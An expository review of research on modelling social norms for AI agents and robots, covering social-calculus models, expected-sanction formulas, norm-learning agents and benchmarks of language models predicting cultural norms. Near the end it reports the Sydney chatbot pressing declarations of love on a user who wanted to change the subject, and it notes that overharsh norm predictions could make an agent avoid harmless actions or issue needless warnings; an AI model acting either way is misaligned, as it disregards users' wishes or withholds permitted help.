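A seller works on the same steps for hours, and in Bhatia's model, people carry their metrics and beliefs from one encounter into the next. A seller who has failed several times may start the next attempt already annoyed, and bystanders may remember what they saw.

Bhatia extends the flower scam to a seller who deals with many clients in front of a changing crowd. How far public perception spreads then depends on where and when people were present, and on their short-term and long-term memory. He considers a seller who approaches clients one after another without a break, one who takes breaks between clients, and one who deals with several at once, leaving one client with a flower while he approaches the next.

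Dempster's rule shows why breaks might help him. Suppose an earlier argument has left the crowd suspicious, so that a mass of 0.3 already favours "no" when the next client takes a flower. After 15 seconds, the crowd's belief in a sale reaches only 0.59, instead of the 0.68 it would reach without that suspicion. If the new client then rudely tries to return the flower, the loss of politeness is about a third smaller than it would be with an unsuspicious crowd. If newcomers replace half the witnesses during a break, the mass for "no" is 0.15, the belief reaches 0.64, and the loss is only about 14 per cent smaller. A longer break would let more of the witnesses leave.

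The seller can use the waiting time to deal with other clients, but a client who is still holding a flower may then see the seller ask someone else for money. The tourist who hurried to return his flower had seen this.

The example takes a shortcut, however. A concrete belief applies to only one scenario, so even if an earlier client never agreed to buy a flower, the next one might have. A modeller would need to add a question, such as "Is the seller honest?", and a function for how the answer affects the crowd's belief about each new sale. A robot that works in one place all day would need something similar, because visitors who saw it push past someone in the morning may judge an ambiguous movement in the afternoon more harshly than those who have just arrived.

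### Learning the functions from data

Adjusting functions by hand becomes impractical as scenarios grow. If people in a culture judge alike, the modeller does not need a separate function for each estimator. But an action can affect each subject differently from each perspective agent's point of view. If the client insults the seller, the insult lowers the client's politeness and the seller's dignity, and the crowd may condemn it while the client thinks it justified. With *n* roles, there are *n*² combinations of subject and perspective agent for each metric. Four roles, two intangible metrics and 16 types of action could require up to 4² × 2 × 16 = 512 functions. Eight roles could require up to 2,048, and more people would probably also bring new types of action.

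Many of these functions are unnecessary. In the first encounter, Bhatia follows only eight of the 32 possible scores for dignity and politeness, because the others do not affect what anyone does. Choosing which scores to follow is easier for a familiar scam than for an encounter the modeller has never seen.

Each culture also needs its own functions. In Bhatia's example, two strangers reach a door at the same time, and letting the other person go first takes five seconds in either culture. This makes a person more polite in his Western functions, while in his Indian functions it has no effect on politeness but makes the person look "wimpish", a quality people want to avoid. Bystanders can also use the action as evidence of where someone comes from. Bhatia assumes these effects and gives no survey of how Indians or Westerners judge such a gesture. An agent with a wrong function would make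 confident but mistaken predictions about that culture.

An alternative is to learn the functions from people's answers. Khan, Streater and colleagues (2013), in *Learning social calculus with genetic programing*, tried this with a scenario in which soldiers and a robot take part in a peacekeeping mission. They used genetic programming for symbolic regression, which searches for the form of an equation as well as its numbers. Their data were a limited set of input-output pairs, of a kind that researchers can collect by surveying people who live in the culture. Genetic programming starts with many candidate formulas and measures how well each fits the data. It then combines and alters the better ones to produce new candidates, and repeats.

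This would base the functions on the judgements of people who know the culture, which hand-adjustment does not do. But a function with more inputs needs more data. The politeness function for returning the flower depends on loudness, rudeness and the crowd's belief. A survey that tried five levels of each would need 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 descriptions for that one function, each rated by several people. With fewer ratings, a search through many possible formulas can easily find one that fits by chance and fails on new cases. Researchers would have to check each formula against ratings kept out of the search.

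Five years later, Bölöni and colleagues were again adjusting functions by hand for the flower scam. They hoped to learn the functions automatically from a small number of scenarios, possibly with deep neural networks, which would make the shortage of data more serious. Training a single model on ratings of many actions, with the roles, metric and culture as inputs, could ease the shortage by sharing data between functions. What the model learned about insults in a shop could then help it predict how an insult would affect people on the Spanish Steps.

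## Predicting how others will react, and learning norms from their reactions

In the flower scam, the client can look rude to dozens of bystanders without any of them saying anything. An action impact function gives the change in her politeness, but an agent also needs to know whether anyone will respond, and how. Observers who disapprove more can even be less likely to respond. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked Americans how observers would feel and act after someone broke a norm. Anger, contempt and disgust made up 65 per cent of the emotions participants expected from strangers, and 47 per cent of those they expected from the person's family and close friends. Yet "do nothing" made up 60 per cent of the responses they expected from strangers, compared with 22 per cent for family and close friends.

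### The expected sanction

A designer can combine the missing steps in one formula. For an action *a* in a setting *s*, the expected sanction is

E(a, s) = Σᵢ nᵢ · vᵢ · Σᵣ qᵢ(r) · cᵢ(r).

Here *nᵢ* is the chance that observer *i* notices the action, and *vᵢ* is the chance that she sees a violation if she notices. *qᵢ(r)* is the chance that she then makes response *r*, such as a remark or a complaint to the manager, and *cᵢ(r)* is how much that response harms the person who acted. *cᵢ(r)* is zero if she does nothing, and negative if she admires the violation and praises it.

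Suppose a woman takes a phone call in the quiet carriage of a train, where a friend, a colleague and 20 strangers could hear her. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Observer | Notices | Sees a violation | Remark: chance × cost | Gossip: chance × cost | Expected sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 × 2 | 0.1 × 2 | 0.50 |
| Colleague | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.1 × 5 | 0.5 × 6 | 2.10 |
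| Each stranger | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 × 4 | 0.3 × 0 | 0.16 |

With 20 strangers, the total is 5.84. About 17 people think she has broken a norm, but she can expect only about one remark. The colleague is one of 22 observers but accounts for more than a third of the total, because gossip at work could harm her, while gossip among people she will never meet again would not.

Adding up *qᵢ(r)* across observers is correct even if they influence each other, provided that each *qᵢ(r)* already takes the others into account. If the designer instead asked people what they would do on their own, the sum will be too high for a crowd, because someone who would speak up alone may leave it to the woman's friend.

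### Which reactions people approve of

The values of *qᵢ(r)* depend partly on metanorms, which are norms about how to respond to someone who breaks a norm. A passenger who screams at the caller may attract more disapproval than the caller does. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) surveyed 22,863 people about ten scenarios in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*. In one scenario, someone used up a shared resource. In four, someone's behaviour was out of place, such as listening to music on headphones at a funeral. In the other five, someone responded, possibly excessively, to another person's behaviour. Participants rated how appropriate the behaviour was, and how appropriate it would be to confront the person verbally, gossip about them, avoid them in future or do nothing.

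In almost every country, the less appropriate people thought a behaviour was, the more appropriate they thought it was to sanction it. The average correlation between the two ratings was −0.77 for verbal confrontation, −0.67 for gossip and −0.39 for avoiding the person. But the highest-rated response to these fairly minor violations was verbal confrontation in 26 countries and doing nothing in the other 31.

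Some of the differences between countries may come from how strict they are about norms. A culture is called tight if norms cover much of life and people tolerate little deviation, and loose if norms are weaker and people are more tolerant. Michele Gelfand, a co-author of the 57-country study, led a 2011 comparison of 33 nations on this measure. Eriksson and colleagues expected people in tight countries to approve more of direct punishment, since formal institutions there tend to be more punitive. They measured tightness in their own survey and took median incomes from Gallup.

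| Response | Mean rating | Correlation with tightness | Correlation with median income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 2.67 | −0.30 | 0.45 |
| Verbal confrontation | 2.61 | −0.05 | −0.36 |
| Gossip | 2.40 | −0.16 | 0.58 |
| Avoiding the person | 2.02 | 0.37 | −0.37 |
| Physical confrontation | 1.80 | 0.50 | −0.67 |

(The rating for physical confrontation comes from different scenarios, so it is not directly comparable with the others.)

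The expectation held for physical confrontation but not for verbal confrontation. An agent that knew only that a country was tight could expect people there to approve more of physical confrontation and of avoiding the person who broke the norm, but would have no reason to expect more approval of verbal confrontation. The agent also should not rank countries on a single scale of punitiveness, because where people approved less of physical confrontation and avoidance, they approved more of gossip. The researchers had standardised each participant's ratings, so a high rating for one response lowers the others, which probably exaggerates this trade-off. Standardisation cannot explain why approval of physical confrontation and approval of avoidance rose together.

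A metanorm is also only a rough guide to behaviour. Participants reported how often they used each kind of sanction, and the national averages correlated with the matching metanorms at 0.40 to 0.60. Metanorms therefore account for between a sixth and a third of the differences between countries in what people say they do, which may differ from what they actually do. *Cultural variations in perceptions and reactions to social norm transgressions* (Chen-Xia, Betancor and colleagues, 2023) compared reactions more directly among 398 people in the United Kingdom, Spain and China. Chinese participants felt more discomfort at uncivil behaviour than British ones, judged the offenders more immoral and exerted more social control over them. Emotions may therefore help to predict responses. *Anger and disgust shape judgments of social sanctions across cultures*, which uses similar scenarios, links both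 emotions to the sanctions people find appropriate.

### Do language models predict who will respond?

A designer could ask a language model for the values of *qᵢ(r)* instead of surveying people. Rai and colleagues tested this with NormReact, a data set of 450 violations taken from Social Chemistry 101. Each of 871 people rated three scenarios, so that every scenario had at least three raters. The raters chose from eight responses, ranging from physical confrontation through gossip and doing nothing to celebrating the violator. They answered separately for observers who were strong ties (family and close friends), weak ties (such as coworkers and acquaintances) and strangers, and said both what these observers *would* do and what they *should* do. The two questions follow co-author Bicchieri's distinction between empirical and normative expectations.

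The answers differed most clearly for gossip, which participants expected but did not endorse. They expected verbal or physical confrontation from 35 per cent of strong ties, 12.5 per cent of weak ties and 8 per cent of strangers. Rai and colleagues attribute this pattern to standing, since people think a sister is entitled to tell someone off, while a stranger who did so might be breaking a norm herself.

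The researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and three smaller open-weight models. They reduced each answer to whether the observer would sanction the violator at all. They then calculated the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted sanctions that were correct) with recall (the share of correct sanctions that the model predicted). Averaged over the six models, the score for what observers would do was about 0.8 for strong ties, 0.7 for weak ties and 0.48 for strangers. Elsewhere, the paper gives 0.69 for strong ties and 0.56 for weak ties. It doesn't explain the discrepancy, but both sets of scores fall as the observer becomes more distant. Scores for what observers *should* do were lower, at 0.62 for strong ties and 0.46 for weak ties.

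Part of this fall may come from the F1 score itself, which can drop when sanctions are rarer even if the model is no worse at telling the cases apart. Suppose a model detects 80 per cent of sanctions and wrongly predicts a sanction in 30 per cent of cases without one. Its F1 score is 0.85 if sanctions are the correct answer in 80 of 100 cases, but 0.53 if they are correct in only 20. F1 scores also hide differences between models. In predicting whether strangers would feel anger, contempt or disgust, Claude had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.73, while Llama had 0.69 and 0.96. Their F1 scores are close, but an agent relying on Llama would expect hostility far more often.

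The typical errors are therefore more informative than the scores. All six models tended to favour action over doing nothing. The open-weight models overpredicted weak ties' gossip by up to 66 per cent and observers' anger by up to 27 per cent. When asked what people should do instead of what they would do, the models moved from gossip to verbal confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. However, the larger models and one of the smaller ones shifted towards doing nothing when the people involved were strangers. The models also largely missed the shame and guilt that families feel when a relative misbehaves, which may lead families to apologise or make amends instead of punishing the relative.

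In the train example, an agent that estimated a stranger's chance of making a remark at 0.2 instead of 0.05 would calculate a total expected sanction of 15.56 instead of 5.84. It might then avoid harmless actions or warn its user about an unlikely confrontation.

Rai and colleagues suggest that online writing contains more outrage than everyday life, or that later training rewards models for firm condemnation. They tested neither explanation and used only one wording of the prompt. They also compared the models with people's expectations, which may themselves be too harsh, because people often overestimate how much others enforce norms. If so, the models' predictions are even further from what observers really do.

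### Agents that learn from public sanctions

An agent can also learn norms from the sanctions it sees. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes simulated agents that can punish each other with a zapping beam. Whenever another agent is in range, an agent can fire, which counts as disapproval, or hold fire, which counts as approval. Every agent receives a record of all these decisions and of what the deciding agent saw just before each one.

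Each agent uses the record to train its own classifier, a neural network that looks at a single image *c* and outputs Ψ(c), the probability that the group would punish the behaviour it shows. With *z* = 1 for disapproval and *z* = 0 for approval, the training minimises

L = −(1/M) Σ [z · log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) · log(1 − Ψ(c))]

over *M* sanctioning opportunities. This loss is small when the classifier assigns high probabilities to scenes that led to punishment and low probabilities to the rest.

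The classifier then determines whether an agent is rewarded or penalised for punishing. An agent that zaps another receives a bonus α if Ψ(c) is at least 0.5 and a penalty β if it is lower. In the main experiments, β was twice α. Reinforcement learning adjusts each agent's behaviour to increase its total reward, so the agents learn to punish what the group punishes and to avoid being punished.

The researchers tried this in two games. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries, and each colour grows faster when it fills more of the field. The agents do best if they all plant the same colour, but half of them get double reward from red berries and the other half from green. Planting also takes time away from eating, so each agent gains by leaving the work to others. In Clean Up, apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on one of two kinds of pollution.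 An agent takes on the colour of whatever it last planted or cleaned and may turn grey when it eats, which makes free riders easy to spot.

Agents with the classifier coordinated better than agents without it in both games. In Harvest, the dominant colour filled more than half the field on average over 20 runs, and the agents earned more in total even after subtracting the harm done by zapping. They did not zap less, so the improvement came from punishing different behaviour. This is good evidence that a shared record of sanctions can help agents coordinate. It is weaker evidence that the method could learn human norms, because the agents could tell from another agent's colour in a single image what it had been doing, and a person's appearance does not show whether they have broken a promise.

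Agents that learned only from sanctions they witnessed did worse than agents with the full record, but better than agents without a classifier. The researchers normally stopped training the classifier after 50 million steps. Results were worse when they let it continue, with total reward rising quickly and then declining. This may be because the classifier gets no new examples of a behaviour once punishment has suppressed it, and so stops predicting that the group will disapprove. A robot that gave too much weight to recent reactions could forget a norm in the same way, because everyone was obeying it.

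### Completing patterns instead of maximising rewards

Joel Leibo, one of Vinitsky's co-authors, later worked with other colleagues on an account of norms that doesn't use rewards. They present it in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* and its 2026 successor, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. They model a person as if she had a language model in her brain that completes patterns from context. She works out what kind of situation she is in and what kind of person she is, then does what she would expect someone like her to do in that situation.

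In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. If she remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, the likely completion is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that a friend asked her to save the apple for him, she probably eats the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would have a similar effect but would come to mind in many more situations. She doesn't need a memory to avoid eating a plate, because her general knowledge already makes that completion unlikely.

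The theory builds norms from such completions in three steps.

1. A *convention* is a pattern that people reproduce because of precedent. To test for one, imagine replacing a fraction *f* of someone's memories of saying "hello" with memories of a different greeting. If a larger *f* makes her more likely to use the new greeting, precedent is guiding her.
2. A *sanction* changes what anyone who hears of it is likely to do, including people it did not target. If someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave, even though the prime minister never hears the remark.
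3. A behaviour is *normative* when a conventional pattern of sanctioning, shared widely among strangers, encourages it or discourages the alternative.

People sanction littering partly because others sanction it. Leibo and his co-authors conjecture that a population with established norms will tend to keep them, and that newcomers will learn them by observing sanctions. They also distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules and recall when needed, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand in conversation. Repetition gradually turns explicit norms into implicit ones, which are then hard to change by argument.

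The expected-sanction formula, Vinitsky's agents and the flower-scam model all compare the consequences of actions on a numerical scale. The 2026 theory treats this way of deciding as a learned practice, which communities such as economists teach and enforce like any other norm. The theory explains some behavior better than social metrics do. For example, people usually lower their voices indoors without thinking, even when distracted. They also obey food taboos that have no material effect, and their tastes change with the company they keep. The theory can explain this behavior without anyone specifying in advance how much each action is worth to people.

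Social metrics explain differences of degree and of point of view better than pattern completion does. Pattern completion easily explains why a tourist accepts a flower that someone holds out to her as a gift, but it is less clear what it predicts about a seller who waits 15 seconds instead of one. The metric model specifies which belief changes and by how much. A designer can also inspect and correct that number, which is much harder to do with the weights of a neural network.

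Leibo and his co-authors argue that their theory is simpler than rational-choice theories because it needs one mechanism, while those theories need both a drive to maximise and a utility function for every context. But this comparison leaves out their assumption that the network learns from an enormous body of human culture, which supplies what the utility functions otherwise would. They also claim that the theory can reproduce everything reward-based theories explain, since a person can learn to act like a maximiser. But a theory that can fit any behaviour given the right memories predicts little until someone specifies them.

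Rai's results also cast some doubt on the 2026 theory, which assumes that a language model trained on enough cultural material can usually stand in for what people of that culture share. The theory is mainly about norms between strangers, and the six models had the most difficulty with strangers' reactions. However, Rai and colleagues tested only models that had received further training to follow instructions, so the harshness may come from that training rather than from the cultural material.

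### When reactions mislead

A learner that infers norms from reactions will go wrong if it counts silence as approval when people stay silent for other reasons. In the quiet carriage, a stranger has only a 4 per cent chance of remarking on a phone call (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05), even if calls break a norm there. Suppose a learner starts with a 50 per cent estimate that calls break a norm, and assumes that nobody would remark on a call that didn't. One silent stranger should lower its estimate only to 49 per cent. Twenty silent strangers should lower it to 30 per cent, if each decides independently whether to speak. A learner that counted those silences as 20 approvals would be almost certain that calls were fine.

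Vinitsky and colleagues partly avoid this problem by giving punished and unpunished cases equal total weight when they train the classifier, according to the appendix. Ψ(c) then exceeds 0.5 for any behaviour that the group punishes more often than average, even if it usually goes unpunished. For example, if strangers remark on 0.5 per cent of everything they notice and on 4 per cent of phone calls, the classifier would score phone calls at about 0.89. It would still miss a norm that people enforce less often than average, perhaps because the people who break it are powerful.

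People's faces can show disapproval that they don't voice. In *A cross-cultural study on emotion expression and the learning of social norms*, participants thought it most likely that someone had violated a norm when a group looked angry (average rating 3.82), less likely when it looked sad (3.17) and least likely when it looked neutral (2.24). In Greece, though, anger and sadness had about the same effect, so a learner would need to know how people in each country interpret expressions.

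*How norm violators rise and fall in the eyes of others*, which reports studies about train tickets, suggests that sanctions can also stop violators from seeming more powerful to observers. A learner that imitated whoever seemed powerful might therefore copy unpunished violations. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) uses stories that would help detect such mistakes. In one version, someone jumps a queue or drops litter and is sanctioned, and in another nobody reacts. A learner that understands the norm should recognise a violation in both.

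A learner can also make the opposite error and infer a norm from a punishment that doesn't enforce one. Agents in Harvest sometimes zap a rival to get at a berry, but these zaps are still recorded as disapproval. Similarly, drivers honk to warn each other as well as to complain. The learner can check whether bystanders object to the punishment, since metanorms would lead them to object if it was unjustified. Others may also sincerely disapprove of a harmless act and punish it. In that case the learner is right to predict the punishment, and is wrong only if it concludes that the act must be harmful.

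Sanctions can also enforce norms that are bad for everyone. Some groups in Harvest settled on blue berries, which none of the agents preferred. A field of red or green berries gives an average reward of 1.5 per berry, because half the agents get double, while a blue field gives only 1. If early random behaviour favours blue, the classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved, and the agents then punish anyone who plants another colour. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in some games their method might produce only harmful or unfair norms.

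A learner that watched Nigerian police officers punish colleagues for refusing to take bribes would correctly predict how officers react to each other, but would also conclude that people approve of soliciting bribes. It would count drivers who disapprove but pay anyway as approving. Checking whether anyone objects to the punishment would not help, because the other officers enforce the same norm. The learner would have to ask drivers and officers, separately and in private, what they think is right and what they believe others think. Even then, it would know only which group holds the norm, and would still have to decide whether to follow it.

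## How well language models predict what is appropriate

Every method described so far needs someone to supply the cultural knowledge. Bölöni and Bhatia wrote the functions for the flower scam by hand, and Malle and colleagues collected norms through experiments and stored them in tables. A large language model is a program that learns to predict the next word by training on huge amounts of text. It picks up much of this cultural knowledge as a by-product, because people often describe and complain about each other's behaviour in writing. A designer can ask the model how people in a given country would judge an action in a given place.

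Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2024), in *Toward Cultural Interpretability*, find this kind of knowledge in a 2023 conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. When Roose asked for its internal code name, the chatbot apologised and explained that the name was confidential. People usually soften a refusal to answer with an apology or a reason, and the chatbot gave both. A programmer would have had to write that step into an older, rule-based chatbot. A few polite replies don't show how accurate such knowledge is, so researchers compare models' predictions with people's ratings.

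### Predicting American ratings of 555 scenarios

The earlier ratings of reading in a classroom, in a church and on a sidewalk come from a data set that Strimling and colleagues used to test language models. Each of its 555 scenarios pairs a behaviour with a situation, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. The 555 American raters came from the recruitment site Prolific and were balanced by gender, age, political views and education. Each rated 50 scenarios on the scale from 0 to 9.

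The researchers asked four models to estimate the average rating that American respondents would give each scenario. They tested GPT-4.5 in May 2025, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro that August. Each model answered five times per scenario, and the researchers averaged its answers. They then calculated each model's mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between its estimates and the actual mean ratings. To rank the models among the participants, they also calculated each participant's MAE, using the distance between that person's ratings and the group's averages.

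| Model | MAE | MAE after rounding | People with a larger error | People with a larger error, after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The rounded figures are fairer, because participants could choose only whole numbers. Even after rounding, GPT-4.5 had a smaller error than 553 of the 555 people. (The abstract gives GPT-4.5's rank before rounding and the other models' ranks after it, which makes the older model's lead look larger.)

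The estimates also correlated strongly with the average ratings, explaining from 82 per cent of the variance for Claude to 91 per cent for GPT-5. GPT-5 therefore had a higher correlation than GPT-4.5 but a larger error. This can happen because a model that added one point to every true average would correlate perfectly with people's ratings but always be wrong by a point. An agent can pick the less offensive of two actions if the estimates rank them correctly, but it needs accurate estimates to tell whether even the better action is acceptable.

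The models tended to make the same mistakes. Across all 555 scenarios, the errors of any two models had a correlation between 0.29 and 0.60. All four models rated kissing at the movies too high, by 1.5 to 3 points, and mumbling there too low, by 2.1 to 3 points. Strimling and colleagues suggest that books and films show couples kissing in cinemas but rarely show the people around them getting annoyed. Mumbling sounds bad in general, but in a cinema it is the most considerate way to talk. Three of the models also rated reading in church far too low, perhaps because they treated it as reading a private book, while people thought of hymns and scripture. The researchers did not test these explanations.

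A few of the mistakes were large. GPT-4.5 rated the appropriateness of reading at 5.29 in class, 2.73 in church and 7.64 on a sidewalk, ranking the sidewalk first, whereas people ranked it last. Its typical error over the three places, again calculated from the squared errors, was 3.2 points. The context-free score, which is the same for all three places, had a typical error of 1.4. These are three of GPT-4.5's ten worst scenarios, so the comparison is weak evidence of its general accuracy. But the model returned only a number, so an agent that received it would have had no sign that these errors were unusually large.

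### What beating individual people shows

The models predicted the average judgement, while the participants gave their own. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness mainly report what they believe the shared norm is. But a participant who knows the average perfectly and disagrees with it still counts as inaccurate.

Each scenario had about 40 ratings, and the median standard error was 0.32, so individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.32 × √40, or 2 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, their average distance from the mean is about 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points. A participant who knew every norm exactly but gave their own honest rating could therefore still have about twice the error of the models.

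A follow-up study, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removes this difference by comparing six models with 320 people who also had to estimate the average. The models clearly outperformed the average person, and many people gave extreme answers even though the task was to estimate an average. The unfair comparison therefore does not fully explain the models' advantage, although outperforming the average person is a weaker result than outperforming nearly everyone.

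An accurate average is also less useful when the agent is dealing with one person. By the same calculation, even a perfect estimate of the American average would miss a randomly chosen American's rating by about 1.6 points. Even if a model predicts the country's average better than a colleague who has worked with the boss for years, the colleague may predict the boss's reaction better. The 555 scenarios also mention only a behaviour and a place, so they do not test whether a model can keep track of who is acting, who is watching and what each of them believes, which is most of what social calculus requires.

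### Differences between countries

NormAd, a 2025 benchmark by Rao and colleagues, tests whether models can judge the social acceptability of etiquette situations from 75 countries. Measuring how well a model represents the differences between countries also requires ratings of the same behaviours in every country, on a scale that shows degrees of acceptance. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, by three of the researchers behind the 555-scenario study, uses such ratings from the survey of 90 societies. People in each society rated the same 150 scenarios (15 behaviours in each of 10 situations) from −2.5 to 2.5. Four models estimated each society's average rating for every scenario.

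| Model | Correlation over scenarios within a society | Correlation over societies for one scenario | Estimated spread between societies ÷ actual spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The results in the first column are almost as good as the American ones, but a model can do well on this measure without knowing much about any particular society. Most of the variation between scenarios is shared across societies. For example, laughing suits a party better than a funeral almost everywhere. The other columns measure what the models predict about each society beyond this shared pattern, and these results are poor. For a typical scenario, the models only weakly identified which societies were more accepting, and the differences they predicted between societies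 were less than half as large as the real ones. Correcting for sampling noise raises the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

It is worth asking whether such weak estimates are better than ignoring the country altogether. For one scenario, let σ be the standard deviation of the societies' actual averages, *r* the correlation in the third column of the table and *k* the ratio in the last column. If a model gets the worldwide average right, its mean squared error over the societies is

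σ²(1 + k² − 2rk).

A model that gave every society the worldwide average would have a mean squared error of σ². Separate estimates for each society have a lower error only if *k* is less than 2*r*. For GPT-5, *k* is 0.49 and 2*r* is 0.54, so its estimates reduce the error by only 2 or 3 per cent. GPT-5.4's estimates reduce it by about 2 per cent and Gemini's by about 9 per cent, but Claude's do not reduce it. These figures are approximate because *r* and *k* are averages over 150 scenarios.

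A designer could not fix the problem by stretching the estimates until the societies looked as different as they really are. By the formula, with *k* = 1, GPT-5's squared error would be almost one and a half times that of the worldwide average. Its estimates vary less than the real differences do, but they point the wrong way so often that reducing their variation further would lower the error.

The models predicted the appropriateness of some behaviours much better than others. GPT-5's correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading the newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The other models showed nearly the same order, and all four did better on behaviours that respondents tended to call vulgar. The researchers suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in these behaviours. The weak predictions for talking are a problem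 for designers of robots that will talk often.

These results give little reason to assume that newer models do better, although they may. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5 on every measure in the table, and GPT-5 made larger errors about Americans than GPT-4.5 did. However, only GPT-5 reasoned before answering, which may explain part of the gap between it and GPT-5.4. The researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 when preparing the paper but did not test either model's knowledge of norms.

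### Whom a robot should help first

A robot choosing which of two people to help can also favour one kind of person more than the local culture would. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) tested this with nine written scenarios set in care, education and public services. In each, a robot had to choose between a larger and a smaller group, a younger and an older person, or a higher-status and a lower-status person. In one scenario, a chief executive and a homeless patient both needed a rehabilitation session.

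The researchers gave the scenarios to GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. They used four kinds of prompt and asked for each decision 100 times, for a total of 57,600 decisions.

They compared these decisions with the Moral Machine experiment, in which about 2.3 million people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. People in all four countries tended to spare larger groups, younger people and people of higher status, though the strength of these preferences varied by country. On a scale from 0 for the ranked country with the weakest preference to 1 for the one with the strongest, the preference for larger groups scores 0.68 in the United States and 0 in Japan.

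To see whether the models followed these differences, the researchers took each pair of countries and checked whether the model favoured the larger group, say, more often in the country with the stronger preference. They summarised the pairs as

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

A model that always got the order right would have a τ of 1, and one whose choices had nothing to do with the country would have a τ of about 0. Over all 864 pairs, τ was 0.09. Mistral Large scored 0.32, and the other three models scored between −0.05 and 0.07.

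Ng and Kasneci report that the models matched Western preferences nearly twice as well as East Asian ones. About 31 per cent of the results in English and 32 per cent in Spanish were adequate, against 19 per cent in Chinese and 17 per cent in Japanese. To count as adequate, a result had to rank the country mostly correctly relative to the other three, and the model had to favour the larger group, the younger person or the person of higher status at least half the time. On the first condition alone, 39 per cent of results were adequate in English, 40 in Spanish, 37 in Chinese and 44 in Japanese. So the models ranked Japan correctly more often than they ranked the United States correctly, and the reported gap depends on the second condition. That condition assumes that a preference about whom a car should spare also applies to whom a robot should help first, which Ng and Kasneci acknowledge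 they cannot verify.

The models' failure to adapt is clearer than the gap between languages. In just over half of the results, a model made the same choice all 100 times. When the choice was between many and few, GPT-4o mostly gave identical results for all four countries. In the English status scenarios, DeepSeek chose the person of higher status about 3 per cent of the time, while Gemini did so about 90 per cent of the time, so who had to wait could depend largely on the choice of model. The models are now old, and each combination of dilemma and domain had only one scenario, so the exact percentages may not hold for other models or scenarios.

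### Settings that a model has to see

In all these tests, somebody had described the setting in words. An agent in a real room has to work it out from its cameras and microphones. EgoNormia, a 2025 benchmark by Rezaei and colleagues, uses video to test how well models understand norms in physical settings. Strimling and colleagues describe the results of EgoNormia and two text-based collections, Social Chemistry 101 and NormBank, as mixed. They say models do well in structured scenarios but struggle when the right answer depends on subtle details.

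Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, compared text and video as inputs to GPT-4. They repeated a study in which people watched 16 videos of robots, some making errors or breaking norms, and rated whether the robot should apologise, explain why it had acted that way, say what was happening, say what it would do next, ask for help, or carry on without comment. When GPT-4 received a written description of each video, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.82 on average. The correlation fell to 0.57 when a version of GPT-4 that accepts images received frames from the video and a transcript of the speech.

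The model described only half of the videos correctly, so much of the drop probably came from misreading the scene. It mistook a picture of an empty box for a successful grasp, and it failed to notice that a robot had driven so close to two people that they had to step aside. An agent that misses this has no reason to apologise, even if its language model has learned a lot about apologies. The model saw only one frame every three seconds, but the researchers had checked that those frames were enough to understand the situations. These results are from early 2024, and models that accept images may have improved a great deal since.

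Even with written descriptions, GPT-4 rated some robot behaviour too highly. On a scale of 1 to 5, it rated saying what is happening and saying what comes next 1.8 points higher than people did, so a robot that followed its ratings would constantly narrate what it was doing. In the survey of 90 societies, by contrast, all four models rated everyday human behaviour more harshly than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points. This is consistent with models' tendency to overpredict anger and enforcement, but a designer cannot assume that models will rate robots harshly too.

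Wachowiak and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on behaviours that people judge differently depending on whether a robot or a human performs them. GPT-4 gave nearly the same rating in both cases. The differences between its ratings for robots and humans correlated with the differences in people's ratings at 0.64 for how intentional the behaviour was, but at only 0.20 for how desirable and 0.03 for how surprising it was. This matters wherever people apply different norms to machines than to each other.

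### Knowing a norm and following it

A model can rate an action accurately and still do the wrong thing when it acts. Sydney's polite refusal came early in its conversation with Roose. Later the chatbot declared its love for him and kept returning to the subject, even though he wanted to talk about something else, until he gave up and ended the conversation.

Most tests of cultural norms cannot detect this. *Cultural Compass* (2026) observes that they mainly use fixed formats, such as true-or-false statements and multiple-choice questions, and proposes testing models in realistic, open-ended conversations. It also notes that earlier work on norms in language models covers how people should treat each other but not how users expect an AI system to behave.

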